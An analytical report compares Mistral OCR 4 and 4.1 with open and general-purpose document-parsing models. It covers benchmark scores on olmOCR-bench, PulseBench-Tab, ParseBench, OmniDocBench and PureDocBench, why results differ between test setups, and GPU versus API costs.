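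The handwriting result can differ from that of the test by Boillet and colleagues, in which an older Mistral model had the third-lowest error rate of 16 systems, because the two tests measure different things. A handwritten line with one wrong letter has a low character error rate, but it can fail a test that requires a particular phrase. Only two systems passed more than a quarter of the tests on these pages.

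OCR 4.1's result on tiny text is harder to explain. It had the lowest score of the nine systems on the French pages, yet it passed 91.2% of the small-print tests in olmOCR-bench. Low resolution is probably not the reason, because Rangapur and colleagues sent every system the French pages at 2,048 pixels on the long side, above the olmOCR-bench standard of 1,288. The French pages may have smaller or denser print. A customer with French insurance policies or terms of sale should test the small print separately.

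### From 85.20 to 81.9 on olmOCR-bench

Mistral reported a score of 85.20 for OCR 4 on olmOCR-bench. The outside score for OCR 4.1, 81.9, comes from LightOn, a French company that announced its own model family, LightOnOCR-3, in October and called it "world-leading" (LightOn, 2026). Rangapur and colleagues repeat the 81.9 figure and credit it to LightOn's post. Elsewhere in their report, they instead cite Mistral's page for OCR 4.1, which has no benchmark scores.

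The best published score in their comparison is 87.6, for Infinity-Parser2-Pro, followed by LightOnOCR-3 at 86.3. OCR 4.1 ranks eighth of nine. Its scores by category are:

| Category | OCR 4.1 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv math | 82.6 | 91.1 |
| Old scans with math | 72.3 | 91.3 |
| Tables | 85.9 | 92.9 |
| Old scans | 47.9 | 58.2 |
| Headers and footers | 91.4 | 95.8 |
| Multiple columns | 84.5 | 85.6 |
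| Long tiny text | 91.2 | 93.7 |
| Base | 99.5 | 99.9 |

Formulas in old books are the largest weakness. Matching the best system there would add 2.4 points to OCR 4.1's overall score.

The test setup alone could account for the 3.3-point gap between Mistral's figure and LightOn's. LlamaIndex reran six rival models with every page at 1,288 pixels on the long side, and they scored 1.8 to 5.7 points lower than their published results. OCRia-1 gained 2.4 points when LlamaIndex gave it about twice as much image data per page, with no change to the model. Mistral may have used sharper images than LightOn did, or sent the original PDFs. OCR 4.1 ranks fifth of nine instead of eighth when its unchanged score of 81.9 is compared with the rerun scores, but that comparison is no fairer to its rivals unless LightOn used the same resolution.

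Mistral removed headers and footers before scoring, but this can explain only a little of the difference. OCR 4.1 already passed 91.4% of the header and footer tests, so passing all of them would add 1.1 points to its overall score.

OCR 4.1 could also be worse than OCR 4 at what the benchmark measures. Benkirane and colleagues had found signs of such a decline between OCR 2 and OCR 3. The difference in setup is the likelier explanation, since such differences are known to produce gaps of this size and there is no direct evidence of a decline. Settling the question would require running both versions with the same settings.

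The outside figures also weaken the case that Mistral made much progress on this benchmark. *Falcon Perception* had measured 81.7 for OCR 3, 0.2 points below OCR 4.1. On old scans, the pass rate fell from 48.8% to 47.9%. Customers who need the new features in OCR 4 and 4.1, such as boxes and confidence scores, still benefited, but olmOCR-bench does not measure those features.

The OCRia-1 report supports Mistral's complaint that benchmarks reject correct formulas written in a different notation. Rangapur and colleagues examined the 440 arXiv math tests that OCRia-1 failed in the rerun and found that 143 of its answers looked the same as the reference when rendered. Counting these as correct would raise its arXiv math score from 85.0 to 89.9 and its overall score by 0.6 points. If OCR 4 lost a similar number of points this way, the complaint was justified, but the effect on its overall score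 was small.

### From 86.2 to 75 on PulseBench-Tab

The gap between the two table results is larger. Pulse scored OCR 4 at 86.2 in June, and LlamaIndex scored OCR 4.1 at 0.75, or 75 on the same scale. OCR 4's June score would have been the highest in LlamaIndex's test, where OCRia-1 came first with 0.84 and three other models had 0.82.

| | Pulse's test | LlamaIndex's test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OCR 4 | OCR 4.1 |
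| Tables with a usable output | Not published | 97.7% |
| Mean score | 0.862 | 0.75 |
| Median score | Not published | 0.82 |
| Perfect tables | Not published | 14.8% |

No other model appears in both test setups, so there is no third system to use as a basis for comparing them. At least three explanations are possible.

The first is missing tables. Both companies used the rule that leaves them out of the average, which rewards a system for returning nothing when a table is hard. Suppose the two Mistral versions were equally good on the tables that OCR 4 returned, and OCR 4.1 scored zero on the extra ones. OCR 4 would then have had to return a table for only 85% of the images:

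0.75 × 0.977 / 0.862 = 0.85

If OCR 4.1 scored 0.3 on the extra tables, the share would have to be 78%. That is low, but Reducto's two modes returned tables for 79% and 80% of the images in Pulse's April results. Pulse could confirm or rule out this explanation by publishing one number.

The same rule distorts OCR 4.1's rank in the LlamaIndex test. It came eighth of nine by mean score, but it returned a usable table more often than any rival except OCRia-1. If every missing table counted as zero, it would score about 0.73, almost the same as dots.mocr, LightOnOCR-2, olmOCR 2 and Chandra OCR 2.

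Table format is another possibility, because Markdown tables, unlike HTML ones, cannot have merged cells. Suppose the invoice table had an extra row on top, with "Amount" above both "Charge" and "Credit". In Markdown, "Amount" would sit above "Charge" only, with an empty cell beside it. Even with every character correct, 15 pairs would match out of 16 in the reference and 17 in the output:

2 × 15 / (16 + 17) = 0.91

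If every table with merged cells lost nine points like this, the benchmark average would fall by about four points. Rangapur and colleagues converted Markdown tables to HTML where a benchmark needed it, but they do not report which format they requested from Mistral. If Pulse requested HTML and LlamaIndex did not, the difference in format could explain a good part of the gap. The choice of format could also have lowered OCR 4.1's table score on ParseBench.

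The published figures do not rule out the remaining explanation, that OCR 4.1 really is worse at tables. This would be surprising, because 11 points in three weeks is a large drop for a minor update, and Mistral had good reason to check tables before it moved customers to the new model. A company that depends on tables can check by requesting HTML, counting the tables that come back empty, and comparing the rest with the originals.

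### No score for the boxes

None of these results covers OCR 4's main new feature, its bounding boxes and block labels. The fifth part of ParseBench, visual grounding, would be a suitable test because a block passes only if its region, type and text are all correct.

The rules for the region are fairly loose. The parser's box must cover at least half of the correct one, and at least a fifth of the parser's box must lie inside the correct one. Both imperfect boxes around the invoice signature described earlier would pass, even the one with an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.49. The text must then match closely, with a word-level F1 score of at least 0.80.

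In the spring, LlamaIndex's own LlamaParse Agentic passed 80.6% of the blocks, Azure 73.8%, Amazon Textract 70.4% and GPT-5 Mini 6.2%. When LlamaIndex announced a public ParseBench leaderboard with the data-science site Kaggle, it listed no Mistral model among the systems tested.

OCRia-1 returns no boxes, and its report leaves out visual grounding. A zero for visual grounding would lower its average from 0.87 over four parts to 0.70 over all five. OCR 4.1 would average 0.69 if it located blocks as well as Azure did. A customer who needs to highlight the source of each answer might see little difference between the two overall, although OCRia-1 would still be much better at tables and charts.

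ParseBench's grounding score would leave most of Mistral's labels untested, because the benchmark reduces every system's labels to five types: text, table, picture, page header and page footer. Even a good score would not show whether OCR 4.1 can distinguish a signature from a photograph or a title from a paragraph, which the redaction and search programs described earlier depend on.

The dataset and scoring code are public, so anyone could check the bounding boxes. Running the 500 pages of the grounding part through OCR 4.1 would cost $2 at Mistral's list price.

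## Free and general-purpose rivals by late 2026

By late 2026, a company could download a specialist document model with about a billion parameters and run it without per-page fees. It could also send page images to a general-purpose model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini and ask for a transcription or a direct answer.

### Small specialists on OmniDocBench

Small models from Chinese companies have the best published scores on version 1.6 of OmniDocBench. Alibaba's OvisOCR2 reached 96.58 in July. Cai, Zou and colleagues (2026) reported 96.87 for China Telecom's model in *TeleOCR* in August, and *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) gives 96.83 for Xiaomi's in September. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) gives 96.74 for OvisOCR2's successor, released in October. These gaps are too small to rank the models. Li and colleagues found slightly different scores on the benchmark's official leaderboard,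 with OvisOCR2 at 96.47 and TeleOCR at 96.91.

Alibaba and China Telecom link to downloadable weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Xiaomi's model is probably available outside the company too, since Xiaomi lists a Hugging Face page for it and Alibaba's researchers ran it themselves. The reports' abstracts don't include licence terms. Models that anyone can download are not always free for commercial use (larger companies have to pay for Surya, for example), so a buyer should first read the licence on each model's page. Xiaomi's score depends on a second model, which finds the regions of the page before Xiaomi-OCR-0 reads them. The Alibaba models read the whole page in one pass, so there is less to install.

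These scores cannot be compared directly with Mistral's 93.07 for OCR 4, because Mistral did not say which version of OmniDocBench it used. Version 1.6 has 1,651 pages, up from 1,355 in version 1.5, and some of the added pages have complex structure. It also changes how formulas in the output are matched to those in the reference, so the score depends less on where a parser divides the content. This should reduce the split-equation problem Mistral complained about.

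The older model PaddleOCR-VL gives a rough idea of the net effect. CodeSOTA listed it at 92.86 on version 1.5, and it scores 94.18 on version 1.6. If Mistral used version 1.5 and OCR 4 gained as much from the change, OCR 4 would score about 94.4 on version 1.6, still more than two points behind the leaders. Xiaomi's comparison on version 1.6 lists "Mistral OCR" at only 85.66, without a model number. This may be an older model, since *Falcon Perception* measured a similar 85.20 for OCR 3.

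Small models reach such scores partly by learning from other models. Eight existing parsers, including TeleOCR and OvisOCR2, labeled Xiaomi's training data by reading each region of a page. The software picked the three parsers whose readings agreed best with the rest, and accepted a reading if those three agreed closely with one another. For OvisOCR3, Alibaba trained five larger "teacher" models, one for each type of task. The small model generated its own answers, and the teacher for that task corrected its token probabilities at each step.

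Both companies finished with reinforcement learning. For document parsing, they rewarded the model using the same three measures that make up the OmniDocBench score.

### Clean, degraded and photographed pages

A high OmniDocBench score does not carry over well to other pages. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* introduces PureDocBench, a benchmark of 1,475 pages that language models wrote as HTML, including invoices, medical records and contracts. A browser turned each page into an image. The reference transcriptions came from the same HTML, and people checked them. Because the pages are new, the models being tested are unlikely to have seen them in training.

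Each page comes in three versions:

- The clean version is the image as the browser drew it.
- For the digitally degraded version, software adds effects such as aging, uneven lighting, photocopying and compression.
- For the "real" version, people photographed prints, photocopies or screens, or took screenshots and put them through social-media compression.

The content is the same in all three, so any change in a model's score comes from the image. Across 58 models, the average score fell by 3.3 points on the degraded pages and 11.6 on the real ones.

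The table shows these results alongside scores on OmniDocBench and Wild-OmniDocBench, a photographed version of it. The PureDocBench scores for OvisOCR3 and Xiaomi-OCR-0 come from Alibaba, and the other PureDocBench scores come from the benchmark's developers.

| Model | OmniDocBench 1.6 | PureDocBench, clean | PureDocBench, degraded | PureDocBench, real | Wild-OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
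| TeleOCR | 96.87 | 87.16 | 79.40 | 69.08 | 88.53 |
| Xiaomi-OCR-0 | 96.83 | 79.48 | 75.81 | 68.51 | 87.94 |
| OvisOCR3 | 96.74 | 85.89 | 82.98 | 78.05 | Not reported |
| OvisOCR2 | 96.58 | 81.53 | 77.29 | 66.49 | 87.91 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 96.34 | 64.46 | 59.29 | 54.24 | 87.36 |
| Unlimited-OCR | 94.00 | 72.05 | 65.30 | 53.71 | Not reported |

Unlimited-OCR scored 22 points lower on PureDocBench's clean pages than on OmniDocBench, and another 18 points lower on the real pages. Both benchmarks use the same three measures, so the scoring formula cannot explain much of the 22-point gap. PureDocBench's pages may be harder, and developers may also have adapted their models to OmniDocBench, whose original pages have been public since 2024. The published scores are not enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

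The test setup also affects these scores. Alibaba ran PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 on the same clean pages and got 70.52, six points more than the benchmark's developers got. OvisOCR3's lead may also be partly due to how Alibaba trains its models, because the company had already trained OvisOCR2 partly on pages rendered from HTML in a browser, as PureDocBench's pages are.

Systems that first divide the page into regions lost 14.2 points on the real pages, compared with 13.0 for specialists that read the page in one pass. Cai and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the rectangles these systems usually draw around regions. On a curved or folded page, a rectangle cuts through some lines and takes in parts of others. These systems improved substantially when the researchers first flattened the photographed pages with software. TeleOCR outlines each region with a series of points that can follow a curve,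 but it still lost 18 points.

Some of the errors in PureDocBench would have practical consequences. On a clean image of a bill of lading, the small model GLM-OCR changed a total of $426,370.00 to $420,370.00, although it copied the amount in words correctly. MinerU2.5-Pro dropped "Hazelnut" from a photographed menu, which matters to anyone with a hazelnut allergy. It had read the word correctly in the other two versions of the page.

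Scores fall similarly on Wild-OmniDocBench. *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training* (2026) describes how the benchmark's developers printed the OmniDocBench pages, bent them and photographed them in different light, and also photographed pages on screens. The four models in the table with a Wild-OmniDocBench score lost about eight or nine points, though the comparison is approximate because the photographed pages come from version 1.5 of OmniDocBench. OvisOCR2's text edit distance rose from 0.025 to 0.129, so it made roughly five times as many text errors for the same amount of text.

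Photographs lower scores less on a third test, Real5-OmniDocBench, where OvisOCR2 scored 92.29. Results on this test also give reason for caution about developers' figures, since Xiaomi reports 95.24 for its model but the official leaderboard lists 92.73.

OCR 4 appears in one test of photographed pages, MDPBench, which has 2,720 public images in 17 languages. The leaderboard lists it at 78.2 overall, with 87.5 on digital pages and 75.2 on photographs. OvisOCR3 scored 88.8, but OvisOCR2 and Xiaomi-OCR-0 scored only 69.0 and 73.0 when Alibaba ran them on the benchmark. Those two models beat every published Mistral score on OmniDocBench but did worse than OCR 4 on this broader range of languages. OmniDocBench rank is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model to process documents in several languages.

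### What it costs to run a downloaded model

The computing cost depends on how fast the model reads and what the graphics card (GPU) costs per hour. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a report on another small model, gives a formula that works out for 1,000 pages as:

cost = 1,000 × seconds per page × hourly price / 3,600

*Boosting Document Parsing Efficiency and Performance with Coarse-to-Fine Visual Processing* (2026) compares PaddleOCR-VL with other models on one Nvidia A100, an older data-center card. The last column assumes the card rents for $2 an hour, though prices vary by provider.

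| Model | Pages per second | Cost per 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL | 1.62 | $0.34 |
| MinerU2.5 | 1.06 | $0.53 |
| dots.ocr | 0.35 | $1.58 |

Even the slowest of these costs less than half of OCR 4's $4. If the card costs $2 an hour, a model would have to take more than seven seconds per page for the card alone to cost as much as Mistral's API.

Speeds depend heavily on the setup. *GLM-OCR Technical Report* (2026) lists GLM-OCR's speed as 1.86 pages per second for PDFs and 0.67 for image files, with one request at a time. PaddleOCR-VL has under a billion parameters but used 42 GB of graphics memory in the A100 test, so even a small model may not fit on a cheap graphics card when it reads many pages at once.

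Newer hardware can cost less per page even if it costs more to rent. Rangapur and colleagues report that OCRia-1 processes about 10 pages per second on one B200, a much newer Nvidia card, with 64 requests at once. At that speed, the B200 could rent for about $12 an hour and still match PaddleOCR-VL's cost per page on the A100. LlamaIndex had said only that it planned to make a version of OCRia-1 available. For simpler jobs, a company may not need a GPU. *OCRia-nano-1* (2026) describes a parser with 8.1 million parameters that reads 27.8 pages per second on ordinary processors, partly by reusing text that the PDF already contains.

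These figures assume that the card is always busy. A card rented around the clock at $2 an hour costs $1,460 a month, even when it sits idle. That is cheaper than Mistral's API only above 365,000 pages a month, and cheaper than the batch service only above 730,000. A company with irregular work would do better to rent the card only when it has a batch to process.

Running a free model also takes staff time, which can cancel out the savings. Suppose a company processes a million pages a month with PaddleOCR-VL and rents the GPU only while it is working. The job takes about 172 hours and costs $343, which is $1,657 less than the $2,000 Mistral's batch service would cost. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, the saving disappears once the system needs 17 hours of work a month. At 100,000 pages a month, it disappears after less than two hours. At ten million pages, the saving would cover about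 166 hours, roughly one full-time engineer.

Two hours a month is not much for a system that other software depends on. *Operationalizing Document AI* (2026) profiles a production pipeline in which reading the text takes about two-thirds of the processing time for an eight-page document. The rest includes extracting fields with a language model, joining the pages, uploading the results and updating a database. After building the pipeline, the team still had to fix the detection of stalled jobs, count retries properly and tune the queues. A company that runs its own model also has to install security updates, test new versions and have someone available when the server stops. With a hosted API, the supplier does much of this work.

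A company that downloads a model can keep the version it has tested for as long as the licence allows, because the supplier cannot withdraw that copy the way Mistral withdrew OCR 4. The price comparison leaves out this benefit.

### Claude, GPT and Gemini as document readers

General-purpose models are no longer far behind the specialists, and on difficult images they are often ahead. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* gives these PureDocBench scores for models released in July and August 2026:

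| Model | Clean | Degraded | Real | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.04 | 81.03 | 74.99 | 79.69 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 79.97 | 79.11 | 75.73 | 78.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.99 | 72.94 | 75.27 | 77.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.15 | 71.73 | 61.59 | 69.16 |

GLM-5.3-Flash, from Z.ai, had the best average of the 58 models, though OvisOCR3 later passed it with 82.31 in Alibaba's own test. On the real pages, Gemini came first and Claude second. General-purpose models lost 9.3 points on average between the clean and real pages, less than either kind of specialist. The general-purpose models were probably trained on far more photographs, while many specialists were trained mainly on clean documents and scans.

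General-purpose models vary too much to be treated as one group. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 12.6 points on the real pages. Claude lost 10 points on the digitally degraded pages and did better on photographs, the reverse of the usual pattern. On MDPBench, Gemini 3 Pro scored 86.4, above OCR 4's 78.2, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73.1 and GPT-5.2 68.6. Li and colleagues report that the general-purpose models on the official OmniDocBench 1.6 leaderboard ranged from 83.76 to 93.70.

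PureDocBench covers models released up to September 2026, so it doesn't include GPT-6 or Mistral Large 4, both released in October. Customers who already pay for Mistral Large 4 would have to test for themselves whether it reads their documents as well as OCR 4.1 does.

Price is the main drawback. When Zhang and colleagues tested commercial general-purpose models in the spring, they aimed for settings that cost about one cent per page, or $10,000 per million pages. Larger models cost 3 to 13 times as much as the cheapest settings of their smaller counterparts, which would be roughly $30,000 to $130,000 per million pages. OCR 4 would cost $4,000 for the same number of pages.

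### When to use which

Users who need boxes around text have a strong reason to choose a specialist model. Li and colleagues conclude from benchmark results that general-purpose models are still weak at locating text on the page. The specialist OvisOCR3 can return a page as a list of regions, each with a box, its content and one of 24 labels. It can also return a box for every word, which OCR 4 cannot do. Its labels include seals, footnotes and charts but not signatures, so it would not directly replace OCR 4 in the redaction program described earlier. The format also has no confidence scores, but a company that runs the model itself can calculate them from the token probabilities.

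OvisOCR3's high benchmark scores do not cover this mode. Alibaba ran the document benchmarks with the instruction for plain Markdown, which returns no boxes for text. In a separate test of finding and reading English text in images, the model scored 69.9 out of 100.

Specialist models also have the advantage of a consistent output format, which matters for software that imports invoices and needs the same structure every time. They learn a few fixed formats in training, while a general-purpose model tries to follow whatever format the prompt describes and sometimes gets it wrong. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* includes a test of describing figures on 182 pages, in which the general-purpose model Qwen3.7-Plus returned unusable output for eight pages.

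The best argument for a general-purpose model is that it can read a page and reason about it with the image still available. GLM-OCR, for example, transcribed the amount on the bill of lading as $420,370.00 in figures but got it right in words. A language model given only this text may detect the conflict but can't resolve it, while a model that also has the image can recheck the figures. It can also answer questions about details that transcription tends to lose, such as which clause someone crossed out by hand. Small specialists are less suited to this. OvisOCR3 accepts questions about a page but scored only 34.6 on the calculation tasks in OCRBench v2, compared with 87.7 on extracting related pieces of information.

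When a general-purpose model reads a page and answers a question in one step, mistakes are harder to trace. If the answer is wrong, the company has no stored transcription to check whether the model misread the page or reasoned badly. The company also pays for the image again with every new question. Asking five questions about each of 1,000 pages would cost about $50 at one cent per page each time, while a specialist OCR model reads the pages once and a search system can reuse the text.

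A company can also combine the two by having OCR 4.1 read everything and sending only the pages with low confidence scores to a general-purpose model. If 5% of pages are sent, this adds $0.50 per 1,000 pages processed when the second model costs one cent per page, or $6.50 when it costs 13 cents. As with human checking, misreadings with high confidence scores are not caught.
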